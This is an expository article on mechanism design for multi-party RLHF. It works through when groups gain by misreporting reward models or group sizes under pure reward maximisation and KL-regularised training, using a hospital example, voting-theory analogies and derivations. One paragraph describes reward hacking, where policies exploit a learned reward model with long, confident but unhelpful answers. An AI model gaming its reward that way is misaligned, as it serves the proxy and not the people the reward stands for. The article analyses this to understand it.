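# Incentives to Misreport Reward Models under Common RLHF Training Objectives

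## Who reports a reward model, and what counts as misreporting it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. When several parties share a model, each reports its preferences to a provider, which trains one model on the combination. A party may then get a model it likes better by misreporting its preferences. This possibility hardly arises in the usual account of RLHF, where a single developer collects the judgements and trains a single model on them. How often misreporting works, and how much the party gains, depends on the training objective, which is the formula the provider uses to turn the reports into a model.

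### From one reward model to several

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data, typically pairs of answers with the better one marked, and fit a reward model to it. A reward model is a function that gives each response (one complete answer to a prompt) a numerical score for its quality. In the last step, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In this step, the language model is called the policy, written π, and π(x) is the probability that it gives response x to a given prompt. The model before this fine-tuning is the reference model, π0.

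The usual reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that a person prefers response x to response y depends only on the difference in their scores, r(x) − r(y). As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score therefore changes no prediction. These scores have no natural zero, so someone has to choose one.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, extend the method to several groups. They imagine a platform that sells fine-tuning to the departments of a company, or to hospitals in one city with different specialisations. The groups share core values but differ in focus. A separate model for each would cost too much, so they train one together and split the cost. Each group is a party with one shared preference. It has a true reward model r_i and a weight w_i, the number of its members,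 and both are private information.

The provider moves first and announces how it will train and what it will charge. Each group then reports a reward model r_i', which may or may not equal r_i, together with a size. The provider multiplies each reported reward by the group's weight, adds the results, and trains one policy on the total. Every member of every group gets that same policy. If the provider maximises

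Σ_i w_i · E_π[r_i'(x)]

and nothing else, where E_π is the average over responses drawn from π, the objective is pure reward maximisation.

A group's valuation of the finished model is its expected *true* reward, v_i(π) = Σ_x π(x) r_i(x). The incentive problems all arise because the provider chooses which policy to train using the reported rewards, while each group values that policy by its true reward. Sun and colleagues define a group's utility as w_i times its valuation, minus whatever it pays. If the provider charges nothing, as in most earlier work on combining reward models, each group wants the highest valuation it can get. A profitable misreport is a false report that gives the group higher utility than the truth would, with the other groups' reports held fixed. A training rule, with or without payments, is strategyproof (or dominant-strategy incentive compatible) if the truth is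 a best report for every group whatever the others report.

### A running example

Suppose two hospitals share an assistant, and a patient asks it about the side effects of a drug. Response A lists every known side effect with its frequency. Response B names the common ones and explains them. Response C gives a short warning and advises the patient to ring the ward. Group 1, a research hospital, likes A best and finds B acceptable. Group 2, a children's hospital, likes C best and finds B nearly as good. Both groups have weight 1, and the reference model gives each response with probability one third.

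| Response | π0 | r_1 | r_2 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| C | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Before fine-tuning, group 1 values the model at (1 + 0.4 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.47 and group 2 values it at (0 + 0.7 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.57. If both groups report truthfully and the provider maximises reward alone, the trained model always gives B, because B has the largest total reward across the groups. The valuations become 0.4 and 0.7. Their total rises from about 1.03 to 1.1, but group 1 is worse off than it was before fine-tuning, so it has an obvious motive to report something else.

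### The penalty for moving away from the reference model

Providers rarely maximise reward alone. A policy that chases the reward model too hard drifts into odd text, and the common remedy is to charge the policy for its distance from the reference model. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π0) = Σ_x π(x) ln(π(x)/π0(x)).

If a prompt has only two possible responses and the reference model gives each half the time, a policy that gives the first one 90% of the time has a KL divergence from the reference of 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. A policy equal to the reference has a divergence of zero. Swapping the two distributions in the formula gives 0.51 instead, which is why Lambert calls "KL distance" a colloquial term.

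The KL-regularised objective is the weighted sum of expected rewards minus this divergence times the penalty strength λ. With λ = 0.5, the penalty for the shift from 50% to 90% is about 0.18. The shift increases the expected reward by 0.4 times the difference between the two responses' weighted sums, so it raises the objective only if that difference is above roughly 0.46.

Sun and colleagues study a wider family of welfare-maximising rules, which they call SW-Max rules (SW for social welfare). The penalty in these rules may be the KL divergence or another divergence of the same general type. It enters the provider's objective but not the groups' valuations. A hospital in the example cares about the answers its patients get, not how far the policy has moved from π0. Because of this difference, a group benefits from exaggerating almost everywhere under a KL penalty.

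### Why the provider has to bound the reports

Nothing so far stops a group from reporting large numbers. In the running example, if group 1 multiplies its rewards by 1.2, the sums become 1.2 for A, 1.18 for B and 1 for C, and the trained model gives A. Group 2 can respond by doubling its own rewards, which makes the sums 1.2, 1.88 and 2, so the model gives C. Group 1 can then multiply its rewards by ten, and this can continue without end because each group can always report larger numbers than the other.

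A KL penalty does not stop the inflation either, and the inflation eats away the penalty. If every group multiplies its true rewards by the same factor k, the provider maximises

k · Σ_i w_i E_π[r_i(x)] − λ KL(π‖π0) = k · [ Σ_i w_i E_π[r_i(x)] − (λ/k) KL(π‖π0) ].

The factor outside the bracket does not change which policy is best, so training produces the policy that honest reports would have produced at penalty strength λ/k. A provider that chose λ = 0.5 and received rewards ten times too large would in effect train at 0.05.

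Sun and colleagues therefore allow only normalised reports, in which all rewards are non-negative and either their maximum is 1 or their sum over all responses is 1. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) had used the sum version in a related setting, where each person's rewards over all available actions add up to 1.

Under the maximum rule, a group can lower its reward for one response and leave the rest alone, but under the sum rule it must add whatever it takes from one response to the others. The choice of rule can also change the outcome when everyone is honest. Rescaled to a sum of 1, group 1's rewards are about (0.714, 0.286, 0) and group 2's are (0, 0.412, 0.588). The total rewards are then 0.714 for A, 0.697 for B and 0.588 for C, so pure reward maximisation gives A instead of B. Group 2 loses because it likes two of the responses and must split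 a fixed total between them. The choice of normalisation, which nobody voted on, therefore also determines how much one group's satisfaction counts against another's. The running example keeps the maximum rule, which its numbers already satisfy.

### Scale, shape and size

A group can misreport the *scale* of its rewards by multiplying them all by a constant, as in the bidding contest above. Normalisation is meant to prevent this, but it fully does so only for groups whose worst response is truly worth 0. For example, a group whose true rewards are (1, 0.7, 0.5) can report (1, 0.4, 0), which is its true rewards doubled and then lowered by 1. Lowering every reward by the same amount has no effect on training, because it lowers the objective by the same constant for every policy. The report therefore has the same effect as doubling the true rewards, yet it is admissible under the maximum rule.

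The *shape* of the rewards is their relative position. Group 1 might report (1, 0.1, 0) instead of (1, 0.4, 0), pretending to dislike the compromise. Sun and colleagues illustrate the problem with this kind of misreport, in which one group exaggerates how polarised its preferences are to pull the model its way. Another hospital could really hold exactly those preferences, so the provider cannot tell from the report alone that it is false.

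Finally, a group can overstate its *size*. Weight and reward enter the objective only as a product, so claiming twice as many members has the same effect as doubling every reward. If group 1 claims a weight of 2, the sums are 2, 1.5 and 1, and A wins. Bounds on the rewards don't prevent this. Sun and colleagues assume a publicly known upper limit on group size, and they leave this strategy out when they prove that groups can benefit from misreporting when there are no payments. That seems reasonable, because a provider can often check a hospital's head count but has no comparable record of the hospital's preferences.

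The same division applies to Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and that learned from its users. Pranksters had it making racist remarks in under 24 hours. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger et al., 2020) distinguishes how extreme the pranksters' messages were from how many they sent. The extremeness of the messages corresponds to scale and shape, and their number corresponds to size.

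### What misreporting is not

People who judge responses also make honest mistakes. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) gives an example in which a labeller prefers one path for an agent over another because she believes the agent will act optimally after training. If it does not, her sincere label can lead to a catastrophic outcome. Sun and colleagues likewise treat errors separately from strategy, as random noise between the reward model a group reports and the one the provider uses. We can tell honest mistakes from misreporting by considering what would happen if the provider switched to another training objective. The mistaken labeller would give the same label, whereas a group that misreports would revise its report, which it had fitted to the old objective.

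Reward hacking is another failure distinct from misreporting. A learned reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and Lambert describes how strong optimisation exploits the proxy's errors. Policies learn to produce long, confident answers that score well without helping anyone, or rare tokens that happen to raise the score. Nobody has lied, and the people whose preferences the reward model was supposed to capture are worse off. In misreporting, the group knows its true rewards, deliberately reports different ones, and gains when the optimiser works well. For that reason, the analysis of misreporting usually assumes flawless optimisation. Real training runs can have both problems, and a KL penalty that helps against reward hacking does not protect against a false report.

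### Where the question came from

Economists studied this problem long before language models existed, in a field called mechanism design, which starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested people will bring it about. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) counts among the field's foundations the theorems on strategic voting by Gibbard (1973) and Satterthwaite (1975), and Myerson's (1981) work on auctions. The voting theorems apply to rules that pick one outcome without using chance, when voters may have any preferences. If such a rule never rewards a dishonest vote, either it allows only two outcomes or one voter dictates the result. Auction theory added the idea that suitable payments can make honest reporting the best strategy, and Sun and colleagues apply this idea to reward models.

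The closest classical analogue is the facility location problem. Suppose a town will build a library at the average of the locations that two residents report, and they live at kilometres 2 and 6 of a straight road. If both are honest, the library goes at kilometre 4. If the second resident instead claims to live at kilometre 10, it goes at kilometre 6, where she lives. Sun and colleagues note that polarised reward reports resemble this behaviour, and *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) draws the same comparison for paid crowd workers who misstate their preferences. The analogy is imperfect because a resident reports a single point, whereas a reward model assigns a number to every possible response, and the normalisation restricts which reward models can be reported.

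Fickinger and colleagues brought the question into AI alignment in two 2020 papers. They studied multi-principal assistance games, in which one machine acts for several people with different preferences and has to learn those preferences from what the people do. They asked whether a person could get a better outcome by misrepresenting their preferences, and used Gibbard's theorems, including a later one for rules that involve chance, to show that in general somebody can. In a small experiment, two simulated people demonstrated routes on a grid, and a robot inferred one reward function from the pooled demonstrations. The second person cared about two features of the squares, with weights 0.9 and 1, and not about a third. When the first person cared only about the first feature, the second person did best by demonstrating honestly. When the first person cared only about the third feature, the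 best demonstration they found for the second person was dishonest. The second person's preferences were the same in both runs, so the incentive came from the conflict with the first person.

Impossibility theorems of this kind prove that a profitable lie exists in some situation, but they don't show how common such situations are under a particular training objective or how much the liar gains. Sun and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) examined how common they are under penalised reward maximisation. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) notes that earlier work on learning from preferences had largely assumed truthful reports, and lists strategic misreporting as an important open challenge.

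## When does misreporting pay under pure reward maximisation?

When a provider trains on reward alone, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest weighted total of reported rewards. This total is R(x) = Σ_i w_i r_i'(x) for response x, and the objective is Σ_x π(x) R(x). If a policy gives probability δ to a response y whose total is below that of the highest-scoring response x*, moving that probability to x* raises the objective by δ · (R(x*) − R(y)). The optimal policy can split its probability only among responses that tie for the highest total. The reference model π0 has no influence on the result because it does not appear in the objective.

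Under pure reward maximisation, a group's report matters only if it changes which response wins. For example, if response B wins whether Group 1 reports 0.4 or 0.35 for it, every patient gets the same answer. A group can therefore benefit from misreporting only if it is what voting theorists call pivotal, meaning that its report can change the outcome.

### Which responses a group can make win

Hold the other groups' reports fixed and let T(x) be their weighted total for response x. The most that group i can do for x is to report 1 for it and 0 for everything else, which both normalisation rules allow. So group i can make x win outright exactly when

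T(x) + w_i > T(y) for every other response y.

If the two sides are equal for some y, the group can only get a tie. Ties aside, misreporting pays when it lets the group replace the winner under honest reports with a response the group prefers. This condition identifies those cases, whereas the impossibility theorems for voting prove only that they exist.

In the running example with equal weights, honest reports give totals of (1, 1.1, 1), so B wins and group 1 gets 0.4. Group 2 contributes (0, 0.7, 1), so group 1 can raise A's total to match C's but not exceed it. If group 1 reports (1, 0, 0), the totals become (1, 0.7, 1). If the provider splits ties evenly, the model gives A and C half the time each, and group 1 gets 0.5. A smaller lie also works, since any reported value for B below 0.3 produces the same tie.

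This gain depends on how the provider breaks ties. Sun and colleagues break them by a further ordering of the groups' valuations, which could give group 1 either A, worth 1, or C, worth 0. Adding an eleventh member to group 1, while group 2 stays at 10, removes the tie. Honest reports then give A, B and C totals of 11, 11.4 and 10, so B still wins. If group 1 reports (1, 0, 0), the totals become 11, 7 and 10, and A wins. Group 1's valuation rises from 0.4 to 1, and group 2's falls from 0.7 to 0.

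If group 2 is three times as large as group 1, the honest totals are (1, 2.5, 3), so C wins and group 1 gets nothing. Group 1 cannot make A win, but by reporting (1, 1, 0) it raises B's total to 3.1, so B wins and group 1 gets 0.4. Group 1 now overstates how much it likes B, the compromise it understated before. If group 2 is four times as large, it contributes 2.8 to B and 4 to C. Group 1 can raise B's total to at most 3.8, so no report changes the winner.

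The same arithmetic covers every size of group 2 when group 1's weight is 1:

| Group 2's weight | Winner if both are honest | Group 1's best report | New winner | Gain to group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.86 | A | the truth | – | 0 |
| 0.86 to 1 | B | (1, 0, 0) | A | 0.6 |
| exactly 1 | B | (1, 0, 0) | A and C tie | 0.1 |
| 1 to 1.33 | B | the truth | – | 0 |
| 1.33 to 3.33 | C | (1, 1, 0) | B | 0.4 |
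| above 3.33 | C | the truth | – | 0 |

Under pure reward maximisation, the incentive to misreport appears and disappears as the weights change, unlike under a KL penalty. When the incentive exists, it can be large because misreporting can switch the whole policy from one response to another.

Group 2 can also gain by misreporting in response. With equal weights and group 1 reporting (1, 0, 0), an honest report gives group 2 half of C, worth 0.5. If it reports (0, 1, 1) instead, all three responses tie at 1 and it gets about 0.57. Neither group can then do better by changing its report, and their valuations are 0.47 and 0.57, the same as before fine-tuning. This exact match requires equal weights and evenly split ties.

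### Lies that can backfire and lies that cannot

A group that misjudges the others can lose by lying. Suppose group 1 believes that group 2's weight is 0.9 and reports (1, 0, 0) to get A. If the weight is really 1.2, B would have won under an honest report, with a total of 1.24. The lie reduces B's total to 0.84, so C wins with 1.2 and group 1 gets 0 instead of 0.4. Overstating its reward for B can also hurt group 1. If group 2's weight is only 0.5, A wins under an honest report, while reporting (1, 1, 0) makes B win and lowers group 1's reward by 0.6.

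One kind of misreport carries no such risk. A group whose worst response is worth more than 0 can stretch its rewards down to 0, which acts like multiplying them by some k greater than 1. Suppose x wins when the group is honest and y wins after the stretch. Then

T(x) + w_i r_i(x) ≥ T(y) + w_i r_i(y), and

T(y) + k w_i r_i(y) ≥ T(x) + k w_i r_i(x).

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives (k − 1) w_i (r_i(y) − r_i(x)) ≥ 0, so the group likes y at least as much as x. Stretching its report therefore never hurts the group, whatever the others report, and sometimes helps. Suppose ten members have true rewards (1, 0.7, 0.5) for A, B and C, and nine members have rewards (0, 0.4, 1). Honest reports give totals of 10, 10.6 and 14, and C wins. If the ten stretch their report to (1, 0.4, 0), the totals become 10, 7.6 and 9, and A wins. The same argument covers a group that overstates its size.

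The groups in the running example already use the whole scale from 0 to 1, so they cannot stretch their reported values any further. They can only change the value they report for the middle response, and whether a group gains from this depends on what the other groups report.

### Pure reward maximisation is range voting

Pure reward maximisation is the same rule as range voting if responses are the candidates and a group of ten is ten voters with identical ballots. *Strategy in Range Voting and COAF voting systems* (Smith, 2005) defines range voting as a rule in which each voter gives every candidate a score between 0 and 1, and the candidate with the highest sum wins. The maximum rule adds only that each ballot must contain a 1. *Examples in which best Range Voting strategy is "dishonest" approval-style* proves that voters never need to score a favourite below the top, so this requirement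 does not disadvantage strategic voters.

The obvious strategy, according to *range voting harmful* (2024), is to give the top score to every candidate whose chances you want to raise and the bottom score to all the others. The intuition is that only the gap between the two leading candidates decides the election, so a voter who knew which two they were would make that gap as wide as the scale allows. A voter who is unsure can weigh the possible races by their likelihood. *Approval Voting* represents these beliefs by a "close-race" probability for each pair of candidates. Smith assumes that a ballot's chance of deciding a close race is proportional to the difference between the two scores on it. On that assumption, a report r' brings group i an expected gain proportional to

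Σ over pairs {x, y} of p_xy · (r'(x) − r'(y)) · (r_i(x) − r_i(y)),

where p_xy is the probability of a close race between x and y. Suppose group 1 reports 1 for A, 0 for C and some value b for B. The part of the sum that depends on b is b · (0.4 p_BC − 0.6 p_AB). This is a straight line in b, so its highest point lies at one end of the scale. Group 1 should report 0 for B if a close race between A and B is more than two thirds as likely as one between B and C, and 1 if it is less likely than that. Its true value of 0.4 only helps to decide which extreme to report.

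The voter therefore has to know which candidates are in contention. *A Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Myerson and Weber, 1993) models voters who act on their preferences and on their perceptions of which pairs of candidates might be competing for victory. In equilibrium, the result bears out those perceptions. Smith proves that a voter who knows every other ballot does best by giving the top score to the best candidate who can still win and any candidates the voter prefers to that one, and the bottom score to the rest. This strategy leads group 1 to report (1, 1, 0) when group 2 has weight 3.

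Approval voting is range voting with only the scores 0 and 1. *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate* (Laslier, 2006) proves that rational voters with statistical information about the candidates' scores vote sincerely. A sincere ballot never approves a candidate while rejecting one the voter likes better. The report (1, 1, 0) is sincere in this sense, although it misstates group 1's rewards. The provider learns that A and B are better than C, but not how much better. *Examples in which best Range Voting strategy is "dishonest" approval-style* proves that with three candidates or fewer, a strategic voter never needs to reverse the true order of two candidates. A language model chooses among far more than three responses, so a group that is unsure about the others' reports has no guarantee that it can preserve the true order without losing out.

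The sum rule corresponds to cumulative voting, in which each voter divides one point among the candidates. Smith finds that the best strategy is to give the whole point to the preferred of the two front-runners. If everyone does so, the result is the same as under plurality voting, where each voter names one candidate. *Preference Intensity Representation* gives a general reason for such equivalences. In large elections, two rules that add up scores are strategically equivalent if they share extremal ballots, meaning ballots that are neither abstentions nor mixtures of other permitted ballots. The honest report (1, 0.4, 0) is a mixture of (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) in proportions 0.4 and 0.6. Middle scores therefore give voters no strategic advantage, and a large range election is strategically equivalent to an approval election.

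A small group can be pivotal if the others have only mild preferences. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) gives an example, scored from 0 to 100, in which one voter's extreme scores defeat a candidate whom every other voter prefers. The same can happen in fine-tuning. Suppose ten departments value response A at 1 and B at 0.95, while an eleventh values A at 0.9 and B at 1. The honest totals are 10.9 for A and 10.5 for B. If the eleventh department reports 0 for A, B wins by 10.5 to 10. The eleventh department gains 0.1, and the other ten together lose 0.5.

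### A few groups are not a large electorate

The case for extreme scores weakens when there are few voters. Smith says his assumptions are plausible in large elections but usually false in small ones, and *Preference Intensity Representation* likewise limits its equivalence results to large electorates. In one of Smith's examples, a voter values three candidates at 10, 5 and 0. She knows the other voters' totals are either (1, 1.1, 1) or (0, 1.1, 1.2), but not which. The ballot (1, 0, 0) elects her favourite in the first case and her least favourite in the second, while (1, 1, 0) elects the middle candidate in both. The honest ballot (1, 0.5, 0) elects her favourite in the first case and the middle candidate in the second, which is the best result she can get in each case.

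Smith also simulated an election with two other voters, one whose ballot the voter knows and one whose scores are random. The voter values the candidates at 1, 0.832 and 0. Scoring the middle candidate at either extreme gave her an expected utility of about 0.835, and the near-honest score of 0.83 gave 0.844. The best score found, 0.58, gave 0.851, so she gained only slightly by understating the middle candidate's value.

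A fine-tuning run with a handful of hospitals looks more like these examples than like a national election. Sun and colleagues analyse one prompt at a time, so each prompt is a separate contest. A hospital that plays down every compromise would win some contests and lose others, so it would need to know on which prompts it is pivotal.

### Why the theorems on misreporting exclude this case

Sun and colleagues' definition of welfare-maximising rules allows a penalty of zero. But their proof that groups can gain by misreporting assumes that the trained policy gives every response a positive probability. They say this assumption mainly rules out extreme cases in which the outcome hardly changes whatever the groups report.

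The proofs assume that every response keeps some probability at the optimum. A small shift of probability between any two responses must then leave the objective unchanged to first order, so the weighted total minus the marginal penalty must be the same for every response. Without a penalty, the weighted totals themselves would have to be equal. When a single response has the highest total, the others fail this condition and the proofs do not apply.

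One of their conclusions is also false without a penalty. They prove that a group has a misreport that is *strictly* better than the truth, whatever the others report, if its rewards are not all equal and its worst response is worth more than 0. But under pure reward maximisation, such a group may face another group ten times its size with a clear favourite. Every report the smaller group could make then gives the same winner, so none can be strictly better than the truth. The stretching argument shows only that the group loses nothing by lying.

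### What happens when training stops early

Pure reward maximisation describes where training ends up if it runs long enough. A simple model shows what happens on the way. Suppose each training step multiplies the probability of every response by exp(η R(x)), where η is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. After t steps, with s = ηt as the total amount of training,

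π(x) is proportional to π0(x) · exp(s R(x)).

For any finite s, every response that starts with nonzero probability keeps nonzero probability. A group's report then shifts the policy gradually, even when it cannot change which response wins. A KL penalty of strength 1/s would produce the same policy, so stopping early has the same effect as the penalty. The table gives group 1's gain from lying in the running example, first with equal weights and then with group 2 at weight 4, where group 1 is not pivotal.

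| Amount of training s | Equal weights, report (1, 0, 0) | Group 2 at weight 4, report (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.093 |
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.048 |
| 50 | 0.099 | below 0.001 |
| no limit | 0.1 | 0 |

With equal weights, longer training increases the gain from lying. At weight 4, lying is beneficial only if training stops early, because more training pushes the policy towards C anyway.

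The all-or-nothing outcome appears sooner when the winner has a larger lead. If two responses start out equally likely, the odds between them after training are exp(s × the difference in their totals). Reaching odds of 99 to 1 takes s ≈ 4.6 when the totals differ by 1, but s ≈ 46 when they differ by 0.1. The close contests that a small group can swing are therefore the slowest to settle. In practice, training also scores only the responses that the model generates. If the reference model almost never produces the response with the highest total, a short run may never find it, and a group that lied to make it win would gain nothing.

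## Why does a KL penalty make exaggeration pay almost everywhere?

Under pure reward maximisation, a group's report matters only if it changes which response has the highest total reward. With a KL penalty, as with training that stops early, every reported reward slightly shifts the probabilities of the model's responses. A group that knows the direction of the shift can nearly always benefit by exaggerating.

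### The policy that the penalty produces

Let S(x) = Σ_i w_i r_i'(x) be the weighted total of the reports, the same quantity as R(x) under pure reward maximisation. The provider now chooses π to maximise

Σ_x π(x) S(x) − λ Σ_x π(x) ln(π(x)/π0(x)),

where the probabilities must sum to 1. Every response keeps some probability at the optimum, so the weighted total minus the marginal penalty must be the same number μ for every response:

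S(x) − λ ln(π(x)/π0(x)) − λ = μ.

Solving for π(x) gives π0(x) exp(S(x)/λ) times a factor that does not depend on x. That factor has to make the probabilities sum to 1, so

π(x) = π0(x) exp(S(x)/λ) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π0(y) exp(S(y)/λ).

*EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising a model's answers during generation, gives the same derivation for a single reward and adds that this policy is the only optimum because the objective is strictly concave. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, notes that economists already know the formula from logit models of choice, and interprets the KL term as an adjustment cost. The policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses when λ is small and stays close to the reference model when λ is large.

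In the running example, with equal weights and honest reports, S is (1, 1.1, 1). At λ = 0.5 the exponents are 2, 2.2 and 2, so B is e^0.2 ≈ 1.22 times as likely as A or C. The probabilities of A, B and C are about 0.310, 0.379 and 0.310. Group 1 values this policy at 0.462 and group 2 at 0.576.

Real training only approximates this policy. As *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes, the common algorithms optimise substitutes for the KL-regularised objective. The announced λ may also differ from the effective one, for example when a training run resets the reference model by replacing π0 with the current policy. Each round then multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(S(x)/λ), so k rounds have the same effect as a single round at λ/k, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows.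 In that paper's experiments, the equivalence held for the learned reward model's score, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets than with a lower λ. The formulas below describe the ideal optimum, and a group that relies on them needs the effective λ.

### What a small change in the report does

Suppose group i raises its reported reward for response x by a small amount ε. S(x) goes up by w_i ε, which multiplies the probability of x by exp(w_i ε/λ), or roughly 1 + w_i ε/λ. Before rescaling, the extra probability is (w_i ε/λ) π(x). Rescaling takes that amount back from all responses in proportion to their probabilities. The group therefore gains r_i(x) on each unit of probability that moves to x and gives up its average reward, which is its current valuation v_i. The net change in its valuation is approximately

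ε · (w_i/λ) · π(x) · (r_i(x) − v_i).

Only the last factor can be negative. The group gains by raising its report for any response it likes better than the model's average output, and by lowering its report for any response it likes less. The factor π(x) makes the effect largest for common responses.

In the running example, group 1 values A above the average of 0.462 and C below it, but its honest report already puts A at 1 and C at 0, so it can only exaggerate about B, which it values at 0.4. The formula gives (1/0.5) × 0.379 × (0.4 − 0.462) ≈ −0.047, so group 1 gains about 0.0047 if it lowers its report for B by 0.1. Reporting (1, 0, 0) changes S to (1, 0.7, 1) and raises group 1's valuation from 0.462 to 0.478. This is less than the straight-line estimate of 0.481 because B becomes rarer as its reported value falls, so each further cut has less effect. Group 2's valuation falls from 0.576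 to 0.543.

Sun and colleagues derive a test for whether a misreport is profitable. For the KL divergence, the test reduces to checking the sign of r_i(x) − v_i, but it also covers other penalties.

A group needs less information to use this rule than under pure reward maximisation, where it has to know which responses are in contention. Sun and colleagues mention that, in practice, averaging the rewards of sampled responses gives a group's valuation. A hospital with access to a model trained on honest or nearly honest reports could sample a few hundred answers, score them with its own reward model and compare each score with the mean, without seeing the other groups' reports.

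Under the sum rule, a group that adds ε to one response must take ε from another. Moving ε from y to x then changes its valuation by about

ε · (w_i/λ) · [π(x)(r_i(x) − v_i) − π(y)(r_i(y) − v_i)].

The group gains whenever the two terms in the bracket differ and it has room to move its report in the better direction.

### Claiming more members

A group that overstates its size adds its whole reward function to S instead of changing one entry. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) contains the general formula for the effect.The paper proves that if a policy is proportional to π0(x) exp(β r(x)), the average of any quantity g changes with β at a rate equal to the covariance of g and r under the current policy. Here β corresponds to 1/λ. The same proof works if we increase one group's weight and hold everything else fixed. For an honest reward report,

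- group i's own valuation changes with its claimed weight at the rate Var(r_i)/λ, and
- group j's valuation changes at the rate Cov(r_i, r_j)/λ.

A variance cannot be negative, and under this policy it is zero only for a group that values all responses equally. Every other group gains by claiming more members. In the running example, the variance of group 1's rewards is 0.158. If group 1 claims 1.1 members for each real one, the formula predicts a gain of 0.0315, and the exact gain is 0.0318. The covariance of the two groups' rewards is about −0.160, so group 2 loses nearly as much as group 1 gains.

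The covariance can also be positive. For example, a third hospital might value the three responses at 1, 0.6 and 0.2 but be too small to affect the training. The covariance of its rewards with group 1's would be 0.124, and it would gain about 0.025 when group 1 claims the extra tenth, so it would have no reason to report group 1 to the provider.

### The best report is all or nothing

The small-change formula gives the direction of a profitable lie. It is also possible to work out how far the group should go under the maximum rule. Fix the other groups' reports, let T(x) be their weighted total, and let c(x) = π0(x) exp(T(x)/λ). Group i's report multiplies c(x) by a(x) = exp(w_i r_i'(x)/λ). This multiplier is 1 if the group reports 0 and exp(w_i/λ) if it reports 1. The group's valuation is

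v_i = Σ_x c(x) a(x) r_i(x) / Σ_x c(x) a(x),

which is a ratio of two linear functions of the multipliers. Let V be the highest valuation that any admissible report achieves. Since no report does better than V,

Σ_x c(x) a(x) (r_i(x) − V) ≤ 0

for every choice of multipliers, and the best report makes the two sides equal. Each term in the sum contains only one multiplier. The sum is therefore largest if a(x) takes its highest value wherever r_i(x) is above V and its lowest value wherever r_i(x) is below V. So the best report is 1 for every response worth more than V and 0 for every response worth less. If a response is worth exactly V, its report makes no difference. The maximum rule is no obstacle, because a group that is not indifferent always has a favourite worth more than V.

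V depends on the report, so the group cannot calculate it before choosing one. But it can rank the responses by true reward and try each cut-off in turn. Group 1 has only two candidates, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). With equal weights, the first gives 0.478 and the second 0.433. The first also fits the rule, since B is worth 0.4, which is less than 0.478.

When group 2 has weight 4, group 1 does better with the other lie, reporting (1, 1, 0). Honest reports give totals of (1, 3.2, 4), so the trained policy gives C 83% of the time and group 1's valuation of the policy is only 0.069. Group 1 values B far more than that, so it gains when B becomes more likely. The lie raises B's probability from 0.17 to 0.40 and group 1's valuation to 0.162. Under pure reward maximisation, group 1 could not gain by lying at this weight. The next table repeats the comparison for other weights, with λ = 0.5 throughout.

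| Group 2's weight | Group 1's valuation if honest | Group 1's best report | Its valuation then | Gain under pure maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.629 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.676 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.462 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.478 | 0.1 |
| 1.2 | 0.401 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.401 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.223 | (1, 1, 0) | 0.305 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.069 | (1, 1, 0) | 0.162 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.007 | (1, 1, 0) | 0.023 | 0 |

The best report switches from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0) where V is exactly 0.4, which happens when group 2's weight is 1 + 0.5 ln 1.5, or about 1.203. At this weight the report for B has no effect on group 1's valuation, so the truth is as good as any lie. At every other weight the truth is strictly worse than the best lie. Under pure reward maximisation, the truth was a best report over three ranges of weights. But the gains from lying under the penalty are smaller than the jumps of 0.4 and 0.6 that a pivotal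 group can get without it.

A lie in the wrong direction still lowers the valuation of the group that tells it. If group 1 reports (1, 0, 0) when group 2 has weight 4, group 1's valuation falls from 0.069 to 0.035. Near the switching point, a mistake lowers the valuation only slightly, because B's report has little effect there.

A group that values every response at either 1 or 0 has no reason to misstate its rewards. V must lie between the two values, so the group's honest report is already the best all-or-nothing report. One example is a group that cares only whether an answer passes a check, though it would still gain from overstating its size. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* observes that training on verifiable answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems, uses the same KL-regularised objective with a correctness score as its reward. Honest reporting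 would be best for a group with graded preferences only if every intermediate reward equalled the group's average, which would be an odd coincidence over thousands of possible responses.

### A single group exaggerates too

Under a KL penalty, a group gains by exaggerating even if nobody disagrees with it, whereas in the examples so far group 1 lies to counter group 2. Take one group of weight 1 with two possible responses, which it values at 1 and 0.5. The reference model gives each response half the time, and λ is 0.5. If the group is honest, the better response becomes e ≈ 2.72 times as likely as the other, so its probability is 0.731 and the group's valuation is 0.731 + 0.5 × 0.269 ≈ 0.866. If the group instead reports (1, 0), the better response becomes e² ≈ 7.39 times as likely, which raises its probability to 0.881 and the group's valuation to 0.940.

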